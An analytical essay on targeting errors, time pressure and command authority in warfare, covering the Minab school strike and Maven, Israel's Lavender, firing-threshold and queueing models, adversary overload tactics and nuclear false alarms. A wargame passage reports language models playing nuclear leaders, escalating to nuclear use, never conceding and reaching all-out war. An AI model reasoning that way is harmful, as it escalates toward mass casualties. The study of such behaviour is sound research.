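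The strike came only an hour into the war, so planners had almost certainly put the building on the list before the fighting began. The pace of the opening day therefore cannot explain the error by itself. The haste that contributed to it came earlier, when commanders were assembling a list large enough for that day. Even that haste explains only why nobody caught the error at the end. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time there was no deadline.

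There may have been too few people to correct it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a "moribund" career field and told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon report found that the department's civilian-protection centre had since cut most of its staff and scrapped a database of records while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. Human Rights Watch (2026) had credited American forces with improving their targeting in the years before. Lawfare urged investigators to ask whether the cuts helped make the attack possible. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the employees who were cut would have reviewed this building, though the suspicion is reasonable.

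A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission concluded American forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This does not mean it found that they knew the building was a school. The mission based its verdict on recklessness, which it called "beyond mere negligence", because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and did not check enough.

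*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit neatly with the account of an old database entry, but both could be true, because a tip about a commander would have seemed more believable if the record still described the school as part of a base. If the tip was recent, however, somebody was looking at this particular target shortly before the strike, and the length of the list is a weaker explanation for the failure to check it.

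President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in June said that "nobody" had attacked the school intentionally. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American attack. An official told the Associated Press, for a July article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. The Pentagon has not published its investigation.

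### How many people died

Published counts range from about 150 to 182. The lower counts tend to come from local officials and investigators, and the highest from Iranian state media. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (March 2026) gives an intermediate figure.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 |
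| Investigators, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given |
| Volker Türk, in OHCHR | 168 reported | Not given |
| Defense One | 175 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | 182 | 168 |

168 appears both as the total and as the number of children. One report may have mistaken the total for the number of children and added 14 teachers to get 182, though nobody has confirmed this. The prosecutor's own breakdown, as Shalev gives it, adds up to 155, not 156. The investigators' count of 157 is probably the best available, because they published it months later and did not rely on state media's total. Even the lowest figure would make this one of the deadliest American strikes on civilians in decades.

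### What part AI played

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. The base was a fixed target that the United States had known about for years, and the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the new walls and entrance, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search could have found the school. That applies to software instructed to search the internet, but software working from the target database would have repeated the database's mistake.

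Bloomberg reported in September on the unpublished Pentagon investigation. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the findings listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes.

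These accounts can all be true. "Recommended" might mean that Maven picked out the building from its own data, or only that it moved an existing record up a ranking. In the second case, people made the error and Maven sped up the resulting strike. We can't infer much from a commander's approval either, because someone who sees only a name, a position and a high ranking has little basis for refusing. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Automation bias may have played a part, but there is no public evidence of what any reviewer saw or thought.

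It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. If the United States could have hit only 100 targets on the first day, a naval base in Minab might not have been among them, and analysts would have had more time to find the fence. But the base might still have been included, since the Guards' navy was a top target. Either way, if one target in 100 has a wrong record, striking 1,000 targets instead of 100 means hitting ten wrong buildings instead of one, even if the software makes no mistakes.

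The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is also unclear how long anyone spent on this target, whether Maven showed its users the warning about old data, and whether a language model had any role in targeting the building. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the claim that the record was outdated is well supported, the claim that warnings were bypassed rests on a few anonymous sources, and AI's share of the blame is unresolved.

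### What Central Command changed afterwards

CENTCOM responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst's discovery can still be lost unless somebody enters it in them.

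Automatic flags could save reviewers a great deal of time. If software flagged 8 of the 10 wrong records in the earlier example of 1,000 targets, and mistakenly flagged 10% of the sound ones, reviewers would have 107 flagged targets to check. At an hour each, ten people would finish in under 11 hours, instead of the 100 hours needed for the whole list. The other two wrong records would go unflagged, and reviewers may look at them less carefully than before as a result.

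Flags help only if commanders act on them. According to CNN, the old software had correctly warned that data was outdated, and commanders went ahead anyway. The rule for flagged targets that nobody has time to review therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the flags. If those targets stay on the list, a shortage of reviewers lets mistakes through. If they come off until someone clears them, the same shortage delays up to 107 strikes, nearly all on genuine military targets. The published descriptions of the new procedures do not make clear which rule applies.

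The Yeshiva World reports no measured results, such as the share of wrong targets that staff caught before and after the changes. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect old intelligence to cause deadly errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that AI reduced it. Harm can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes, so this does not prove that Maven caused the increase.

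### Target generation in Gaza

People had entered the wrong target in Minab years before, but in Gaza, Israeli software reportedly helped create the entries. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's military, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 per year. Another system, Lavender, rates how likely individual people are to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in 2023, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike.

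Ten reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in less than 21 hours. If they spent an hour on each, they would need about five months of work around the clock. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, although Israel did not attack everyone listed.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. The officers and the military agree that a person reviews each target, but disagree about whether that review is thorough enough to find an error. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long reviewers spent and how often they rejected a name.

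## How an opponent forces a wrong or premature response

American planners chose the date of their first strike on Iran, so they could have spent weeks checking their target list. But for a force under attack, the opponent decides when the missiles arrive, how many come at once and how closely they resemble something harmless. The opponent therefore sets much of the defenders' response threshold, which is the deadline or level of evidence at which they must act or accept the consequences of not acting.

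An opponent can change a crew's deadline and the quality of its evidence independently. A missile that appears very late leaves little time, even if it is unmistakable. An unidentified aircraft that circles for an hour and ignores the radio leaves plenty of time, but the crew may get no better evidence and must still decide how much doubt to accept before firing.

### Imposed deadlines

The time a crew has to respond to an incoming weapon is the usable warning distance divided by the weapon's speed. The usable distance runs from where the crew detects the weapon to the last point where firing would still help. Against a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the crew has 83 seconds if the usable distance is 25 km and 33 seconds if it is 10 km.

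If identifying the track and getting permission to fire take 45 seconds, the decision margin is 38 seconds at 25 km and −12 seconds at 10 km. An opponent can cause this drop, without any change in the crew's competence, by flying lower, jamming the radar or firing from closer in.

Forces often meet such deadlines by deciding beforehand. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes the American C-RAM system, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. In fractions of a second it verifies that fire is incoming. It also checks that shooting would not endanger friendly aircraft, and in autonomous mode it then fires without human approval. A person still makes the decision when switching that mode on, perhaps hours before there is a target. An opponent can exploit this too, since small attacks at irregular intervals give a base good reason to leave the weapon in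 autonomous mode all day.

Kallberg (2018) argues in *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* that if one side in a cyber conflict acts fast enough, the other can no longer understand events at all, and its OODA loop disappears. The paper is a short research note that introduces a concept and has no data. It also assumes that the slower side becomes harmless, but a force that no longer understands what is happening may fall back on a crude rule and start shooting.

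### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory shows how an opponent can change the evidence level. Suppose a crew combines everything it knows about a track, such as course, speed and IFF replies, into one score for how hostile it looks. Scores vary among both friendly and hostile tracks, and the two ranges overlap. In the standard model, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A crew that treats a track as hostile when its score is above the midpoint between the averages classifies 69% of tracks correctly when d′ is 1 and 84% when it is 2. When d′ is 0, the scores don't help the crew tell friendly tracks from hostile ones.

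Halfway is seldom the best place for the line. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, the crew should fire only when the score is at least β times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a friendly one, where

β = (friendly tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (cost of a wrong shot ÷ cost of a miss)

If friendly tracks have an average score of 0, this puts the firing line at a score of

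d′/2 + ln β / d′

If 10% of tracks are hostile, there are nine friendly tracks for each hostile one. If both mistakes are equally bad, β, the likelihood ratio needed to justify firing, is 9. With d′, the measure of how well the operator can tell hostile tracks from friendly ones, at 2, the threshold for firing is 2.10. But a wrong shot might kill two airmen and a missed missile 40 sailors, which makes a miss 20 times as bad and reduces β to 0.45. Haste may also reduce d′ to 1.

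| Situation | β | d′ | Firing line | Friendly tracks fired on | Hostile tracks fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 9 | 2 | 2.10 | 2% | 46% |
| A miss costs 20 times more | 0.45 | 2 | 0.60 | 27% | 92% |
| A miss costs 20 times more, and haste blurs the evidence | 0.45 | 1 | −0.30 | 62% | 90% |

The crew in the bottom row is limiting its losses, not panicking, when it moves its firing threshold from 0.60. If it kept the threshold there, it would fire on only 27% of friendly tracks, but it would let through 34% of hostile ones instead of 10%, and the total loss would be about a quarter higher.

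When firing on a friendly track is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, blurred evidence has the opposite effect, and the crew should hardly ever fire. With β = 9 and d′ = 1, a crew following the best policy fires on only about 5% of hostile tracks and fewer than 1% of friendly ones. The same jamming can therefore make one force passive and another quick to fire, depending on which mistake each fears more.

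A shorter deadline also leaves the crew with less evidence. If every second brings equally good and independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of time. Suppose 83 seconds of watching gives a d′ of 2. In 33 seconds the crew reaches only 1.26, and the best firing threshold under the 20-to-1 costs would then have it fire on 50% of friendly tracks instead of 27%.

A mass attack also lowers β, to 0.05 if half of all tracks are hostile. Even with d′ = 2, the best policy then results in firing on 69% of friendly tracks. Aircraft returning to their carrier during such an attack face this risk.

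No crew knows these ratios exactly, and real evidence doesn't follow bell curves. The formula also leaves out law and rules of engagement, which can forbid a shot at an unidentified aircraft even when shooting would minimise expected losses. The formula does show that a force can do more harm to its own side without becoming less careful.

### Too many tracks at once

So far the crew has had time to look at every track. An opponent can also send more than the defenders can examine. Suppose a ship has four decision cells, small teams that each handle one track at a time. A track that arrives when all four are busy gets no attention, because a missile with 33 seconds to fly will not wait in a queue. If tracks arrive at random, the Erlang loss formula gives the share that nobody examines:

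B = (aⁿ/n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

Here n is the number of cells and a is the offered load, which is the number of arrivals per minute multiplied by the minutes each takes to handle. If each track takes one minute, a equals the number of arrivals per minute.

| Offered load | Share lost with four cells | Tracks examined per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 31% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 57% | 3.4 |

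At a load of 4, the cells have just enough time on average to handle every track, but they still lose nearly a third of arrivals because random arrivals bunch together and leave gaps. An opponent can bunch arrivals more than chance would. If eight tracks arrive together every four minutes, the average load is only 2, but no cell is free for four of the eight.

Decoys work the same way. If two real missiles and six decoys arrive each minute, 57% of the real missiles go unexamined, even if the crew never mistakes a decoy for a missile. Doubling the cells to eight would still leave 24% unexamined, and getting below 10% would take 11 cells. Spending 30 seconds on each track instead of 60 would halve the load and cut the unexamined share to 31%. But d′ would fall from 2 to 1.4 under the square-root rule, and with the 20-to-1 weighting of errors, the crew should then fire on 44% of the friendly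 tracks it examines.

Sharing the work between ships also helps. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) applies queueing theory to ships that defend themselves together. In the simpler loss formula, two ships working separately, each with two cells and a load of 2, lose 40% of arrivals. If either ship can take any track, the loss falls to 31%. An opponent who jams the link between them can push the loss back to 40% without sending another missile.

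### Inducing an overload

A headquarters can be overloaded by its own internal traffic as well as by incoming tracks. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) uses a model in which wrong orders come back as new work to suggest how an adversary might cause a collapse. A brief burst of pressure can be enough to collapse a headquarters that is already near its limit, so the adversary would not have to sustain it.

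An opponent can use misleading or conflicting information to force units to consult one another. A false report can do harm even if the staff doesn't believe it. Suppose 10% of tracks are hostile and two sources are each right 90% of the time. If one source reports a track as hostile, the probability that it is hostile rises to 50%. If the other then reports it as friendly, the probability falls back to 10%, and the staff has less time left but knows no more about the track than it did at the start.

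An adversary can also create events that several units must handle together, such as a raid along the boundary between two divisions. As evidence that coordination hurts performance, Hubbard and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which operators on a simulated air-intercept task did better when they worked independently. Jin and Levis's results support independence less, because their hierarchical teams began to fail at about the point where members stopped coordinating.

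A third suggestion is to publicise every mistake that field units make, so that their superiors insist on tighter control. More requests and answers then have to pass along the chain of command, and each extra approval makes it more likely that the answer will come too late. Citizens and courts also use publicity about real mistakes to hold an armed force to account, and a commander who treats all of it as enemy action would learn nothing from it.

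Hubbard and colleagues also expect a clever adversary to involve the weakest unit in a critical task, so that the unit's superiors cannot let it fail. In their simulations, consistent symptoms appeared well before a collapse, which would give a staff time to reorganise. An adversary therefore has good reason to target whoever monitors the staff's workload.

They call their model "intellective", meaning that it is small, abstract and useful for suggesting ideas for others to test. They report no case in which an attacker tried these methods and someone measured the target's workload, so the advice rests on the model alone.

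### Intended effects and lucky ones

An opponent whose attack leads to a mistake may not have planned it, and a planned effect is easier to repeat. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) propose that an attacker's objective should name the people it targets, the time window and the decision it is meant to affect. Analysts could then measure whether decisions within that window became slower, less accurate or more useful to the attacker. Their case study is invented, but the standard is sensible because an effect that nobody specified beforehand is weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

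The Iranian account of the Kuwait shootdowns does not meet that standard. In an interview that Iranian state television aired on 17 June 2026, three men who said they were the pilots described attacking Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, with two F-5 fighters. They said they flew below 15 metres in radio silence, and the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their fighters shot down the American F-15s. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) notes that the men's faces were obscured and their flight suits had no rank or unit badges.

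CENTCOM's statement supports part of this account because it mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft at the time, but it doesn't support the claim that those attacks caused the friendly fire. Nobody has published what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or believed, and the men had an obvious reason to claim credit on state television. Even if their whole story is true, they were trying to bomb a base and caused the friendly fire by luck.

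In other cases, too, the opponent seems to have contributed to an error without planning it. Houthi missiles and drones had kept the Gettysburg's strike group busy for hours before the cruiser fired on friendly jets, but there is no public evidence that the Houthis planned for that. Iraq's attack on USS Stark in 1987 led the US Navy to loosen its rules on firing first. The next year USS Vincennes shot down an airliner from Iran, Iraq's enemy, though nobody suggests that Iraq intended this.

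In the firing formula, each of these attacks raised the share of hostile tracks or the apparent harm from a miss. An ordinary attack therefore makes friendly fire more likely, even if the opponent has no theory of how its enemy makes decisions.

### Nuclear warning time

With nuclear weapons, both mistakes are catastrophic. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by U.S. Senators Hart and Goldwater, puts the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner. Suppose officers need eight minutes to judge whether an attack is real, and sending orders and launching takes another ten. The president then has 12 minutes to decide if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A missile that takes 15 minutes would land three minutes before the launch was complete, even if the president decided instantly.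 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a launch and ground radars to track the missile, so two different physical effects had to indicate a missile. Hart and Goldwater describe how hard it was to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the staff with irrelevant detections. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. They never convened the missile attack conference,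 which would include the president.

In those figures, a possible threat appeared about every four days. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000 (an invented figure), there are about 27,000 false alarms for each real attack. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in 100, which lowers the ratio to about 27 to one. Officers using the same equipment could then reasonably believe an attack was real on evidence a thousand times weaker.

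### What stopped the false alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom later wrote of wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The warning was false, because a radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

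Five weeks later, on 9 November, data simulating an attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs missile warning. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, and within eight minutes NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. A memo to the president, quoted in the Archive's *False Alarm*, said the system had "properly and automatically" sent the warning on to command centres in three countries. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. According to the memoir, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

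On 3 June 1980, the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip was randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure.

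In November 1979, several command posts saw simulated data that had all the signs of an all-out attack (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The officers could tell that the warning was false only by checking the sensors themselves.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, mainly because he thought a real attack would have used far more missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The article adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. But Soviet forces were designed mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a wrong report from him would probably not have led straight to a launch.

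These alarms show what an opponent could exploit, although no opponent caused them. An attacker who knew that officers dismiss small or disorderly warnings could make the start of a real attack look like a fault. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed stray data. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders in June 1980 not to move forces on unconfirmed computer-generated warnings. That order makes a false reaction less likely, but it would delay the response to a real attack by minutes.

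Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's errors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, thought that NORAD's changes should prevent both kinds of failure from happening again. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, warned Carter that an unrelated fault could still cause another false alert, but was confident that people would catch that too. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, because a false alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have gone differently. The record is too short to settle this, and it comes entirely from peacetime. Counting the repeat of the chip fault on 6 June, officers caught all five serious false alarms, but even if they failed 45% of the time, they would have a 5% chance of catching all five.

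### Deciding in advance

A state can decide beforehand what its forces will do if its leader has only minutes to respond or is dead. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include launching under attack, before the incoming missiles land. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear-weapons scholar Bruce Blair, who thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

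The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, largely because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders first. If conditions such as nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership were met, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Such a system can reduce the pressure on leaders to launch quickly on an uncertain warning, if they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths. But such a system gives the decision to a handful of people with almost no information.

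*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) sets out the case for fully automatic retaliation, using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that strikes back by itself. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's nerve. But a false alarm, a hacked sensor or a faked attack could then start a war that nobody could stop. Johnson concludes that the risks outweigh any bargaining advantage and admits that the arguments are mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. Jensen and colleagues report that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

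AI could still assess the warning data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is right. In June 1980, US officers rejected the warning because they could compare it with the sensor data behind it. Officers could not make that comparison if an AI system gave them only its conclusion.

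### When two fast systems watch each other

After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, raise their own alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

In a fictional scenario by Price and colleagues, the American system can only advise, while the Chinese one can also start preparations such as logistics and cyber defence by itself. A fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel at 4:35 a.m., shortly before an American carrier group enters the area, and the Chinese system begins its preparations. The American system interprets these as signs of an attack and recommends a show of force, which the Chinese system interprets as preparation for a strike. At 5:20 Chinese leaders authorise a pre-emptive attack, and an hour later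 millions are dead. People approve every use of force. The story shows how two systems could cause a war even if each responded sensibly to the other's precautions, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

In a simple model, such a reaction grows when each side answers the other's latest rise in readiness with a larger one. Suppose one side raises its readiness by 10 points by mistake, and each answer is 1.2 times as large as the rise before it. The rises begin 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, and the ninth answer is above 50. If each answer takes a day, leaders have nine days to notice before the rises pass 50 points. They have an hour and a half if each answer takes ten minutes, and 90 seconds if each takes ten seconds. In this model, faster machines leave people less time to stop the reaction but do not make it grow.

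The reaction dies away if the product of the two multipliers is below 1. For example, if one side overreacts with a multiplier of 1.5 and the other answers with 0.6, the product is 0.9. So one cautious side can stop the spiral without the other's agreement, though it has to accept being less ready than its opponent for a while.

### Deadlines in wargames and experiments

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other 12 the scenario ended at a fixed turn. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but in only 17% of the open-ended ones. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

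Time pressure may have made GPT-5.2 dangerous, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The models also went through the same steps of reflection and forecasting on every turn, with or without a deadline. The deadline set a date after which a loss became final, but it did not shorten the time they had to think. This may be a good model of a leader who expects to lose power on a known date, but it is little evidence of how an officer would act with eight minutes to decide.

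The models also played few games, and each pair played each scenario only once. If the deadline had made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Models often change their answer when asked the same question again, so a single game is weak evidence of what a model would do in the next one. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

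Payne's results on threats are directly relevant to interacting systems. After one model took a nuclear action, including threats, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The game also randomly replaced some moves with more aggressive ones, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because such an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

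In late 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran a virtual-reality experiment called The Nuclear Biscuit. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Each played the president and had 15 minutes to respond to incoming missiles, with a choice of strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Kütt said in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most chose one of the strikes and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

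The options offered may have mattered as much as the time pressure. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is explicit, while most retaliate when it is missing. Many people also approve of nuclear strikes without time pressure. In a 2017 survey described by Scientific American, about 56% would approve a nuclear strike on Iran that killed 100,000 people to save 20,000 American soldiers. An opponent who forces a quick decision therefore gets whatever response the planners offered the leader, and planners can include waiting as an option without giving anything up.

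### Removing the deadline

A state can also arrange its forces so that nobody has to decide within minutes. If enough of its missiles would survive an attack, such as those on submarines at sea, it can retaliate hours or days later. In the firing formula, waiting through a real attack then does much less harm. If that harm falls to a tenth, the evidence must be ten times as strong to justify a launch. Political leaders can add a rule that they will not order retaliation until they have confirmed nuclear explosions on the ground, because a faulty chip cannot imitate those.

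The main argument for taking America's land-based missiles off high alert is that a false warning is much more dangerous when the missiles can launch immediately. This also explains why Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests.

Even a state with invulnerable submarines has to decide quickly if it doubts its leaders would survive an attack, because nobody might be left to order a launch. That doubt led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network early in an attack, leaving the United States dependent on whatever aircraft had taken off in time. If missiles have been taken off alert, putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack and start the kind of reaction that taking them off alert was meant to prevent.

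These objections show that a slow posture needs protected communications and a clear line of succession as well as submarines. They don't show that launching on warning is safer, because although it removes the risk of losing missiles on the ground, it leaves the country dependent on officers catching every false alarm, even during a crisis.

A ship with 33 seconds of warning cannot wait for an explosion to confirm the attack, because its interceptors are useful only before the missile hits. It has to gain time by detecting the missile further away, or know beforehand which aircraft are friendly so that it needs less time.

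## How authority moves under pressure and what it costs

A force that cannot gain time with better sensors can still save some by changing who makes decisions. Under pressure, authority moves up to senior commanders, down to junior ones, or to machines and rules written in advance. Each move saves one scarce resource but uses up another.

| Direction | Usual trigger | What it saves | What it uses up |
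|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A costly mistake, distrust of juniors, or several units needing the same weapon | Experienced officers and scarce weapons | Time and communications |
| Down | Late orders, lost links or an overloaded headquarters | Time, communications and senior officers' attention | Trained junior leaders |
| Across | Deadlines too short for people, or too many items for the staff | Time and staff | The ability to cope with situations nobody foresaw |

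The same equipment can move authority up or down the chain of command. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers about command and automation. In theory, a shared digital map lets scattered units act together without asking for instructions. Several of the officers had seen the opposite, because a general who can watch a platoon on a screen often starts directing it. One complained that the army had given authority to "people with the least situational awareness". Some thought senior officers reach down because tactics are what they know best. Others believed mission command was still working well. We can't tell from 17 interviews which experience is more common.

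### Command by negation, step by step

In both command by permission and command by negation, a subordinate first makes a plan and reports it. Under command by negation, the subordinate then goes ahead when the time is right but stays ready to abort. American naval officers mark such a report UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed".

An overloaded headquarters has to ignore some messages. Hubbard and colleagues favour command by negation, in which units act unless headquarters objects, because an ignored message then does not stop a unit from acting.

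They do not discuss mistaken plans, which will certainly go ahead if nobody reads the report. The table uses the same 100 proposed strikes as the discussion of second approvals, with 80 sound and 20 mistaken. As before, a superior who reads a proposal in time approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the mistaken ones.

| Messages read in time | By permission: sound strikes | By permission: mistaken strikes | By negation: sound strikes | By negation: mistaken strikes |
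|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 4 | 72 | 4 |
| 75% | 54 | 3 | 74 | 8 |
| 50% | 36 | 2 | 76 | 12 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The two rules differ only when nobody reads a message in time. The plan in it then goes ahead under negation but not under permission. If the superior misses messages at random, the unread ones include four sound plans for every mistaken one. Negation is therefore the better rule as long as a mistaken strike does less than four times as much harm as a sound one does good. That threshold is the same whether the superior misses a tenth of the messages or nearly all of them. It would rise to 19 if only 5% of the subordinates' plans were mistaken, so the case for command by negation depends mainly on training junior officers well.

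A veto also has to arrive before the action becomes irreversible. The strike group's staff failed to veto in time on the night USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. Some actions that make sense locally, such as firing on a boat near a disputed border during peace talks, have consequences that only a superior can see. A force can deal with this by listing the kinds of action that still need permission and using command by negation for the rest. But if the list grows after every mistake, the force returns to command by permission and the late approvals that negation was meant to prevent.

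### Shedding load and coordinating less

In load shedding, a headquarters deliberately ignores some requests and tells subordinates to solve those problems themselves. In the overload model with K = 2, a staff that tries to handle seven new tasks per step collapses. If it ignores one of the seven, it gets about 98% of its decisions right.

Load shedding works only if the unit whose request is ignored has the authority and means to act on its own. Otherwise it asks again, and the backlog keeps growing. Someone also has to choose which messages to ignore, often after only a glance. This protects a staff from overload but makes it more likely to miss an important message. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly set aside warnings about outdated intelligence because acting on them would have delayed the target lists.

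Coordinating less saves work in a similar way. Six units that all have to consult one another form 15 pairs. If a commander divides them into two groups of three with separate sectors, only six pairs have to consult. Hubbard and colleagues cite research in which teams under high stress tended to do better when they could communicate less.

Their simulation shows a limit to the saving. A foreman, a scout and a robot fight a fire in a chemical plant, and the program searches for the best way to divide the decisions among them. It also chooses whether each one shares information automatically or only when asked. The robot cannot choose a flight path until it knows where to drop its load, so the simulation assigns zero accuracy to any decision made without the information it depends on.

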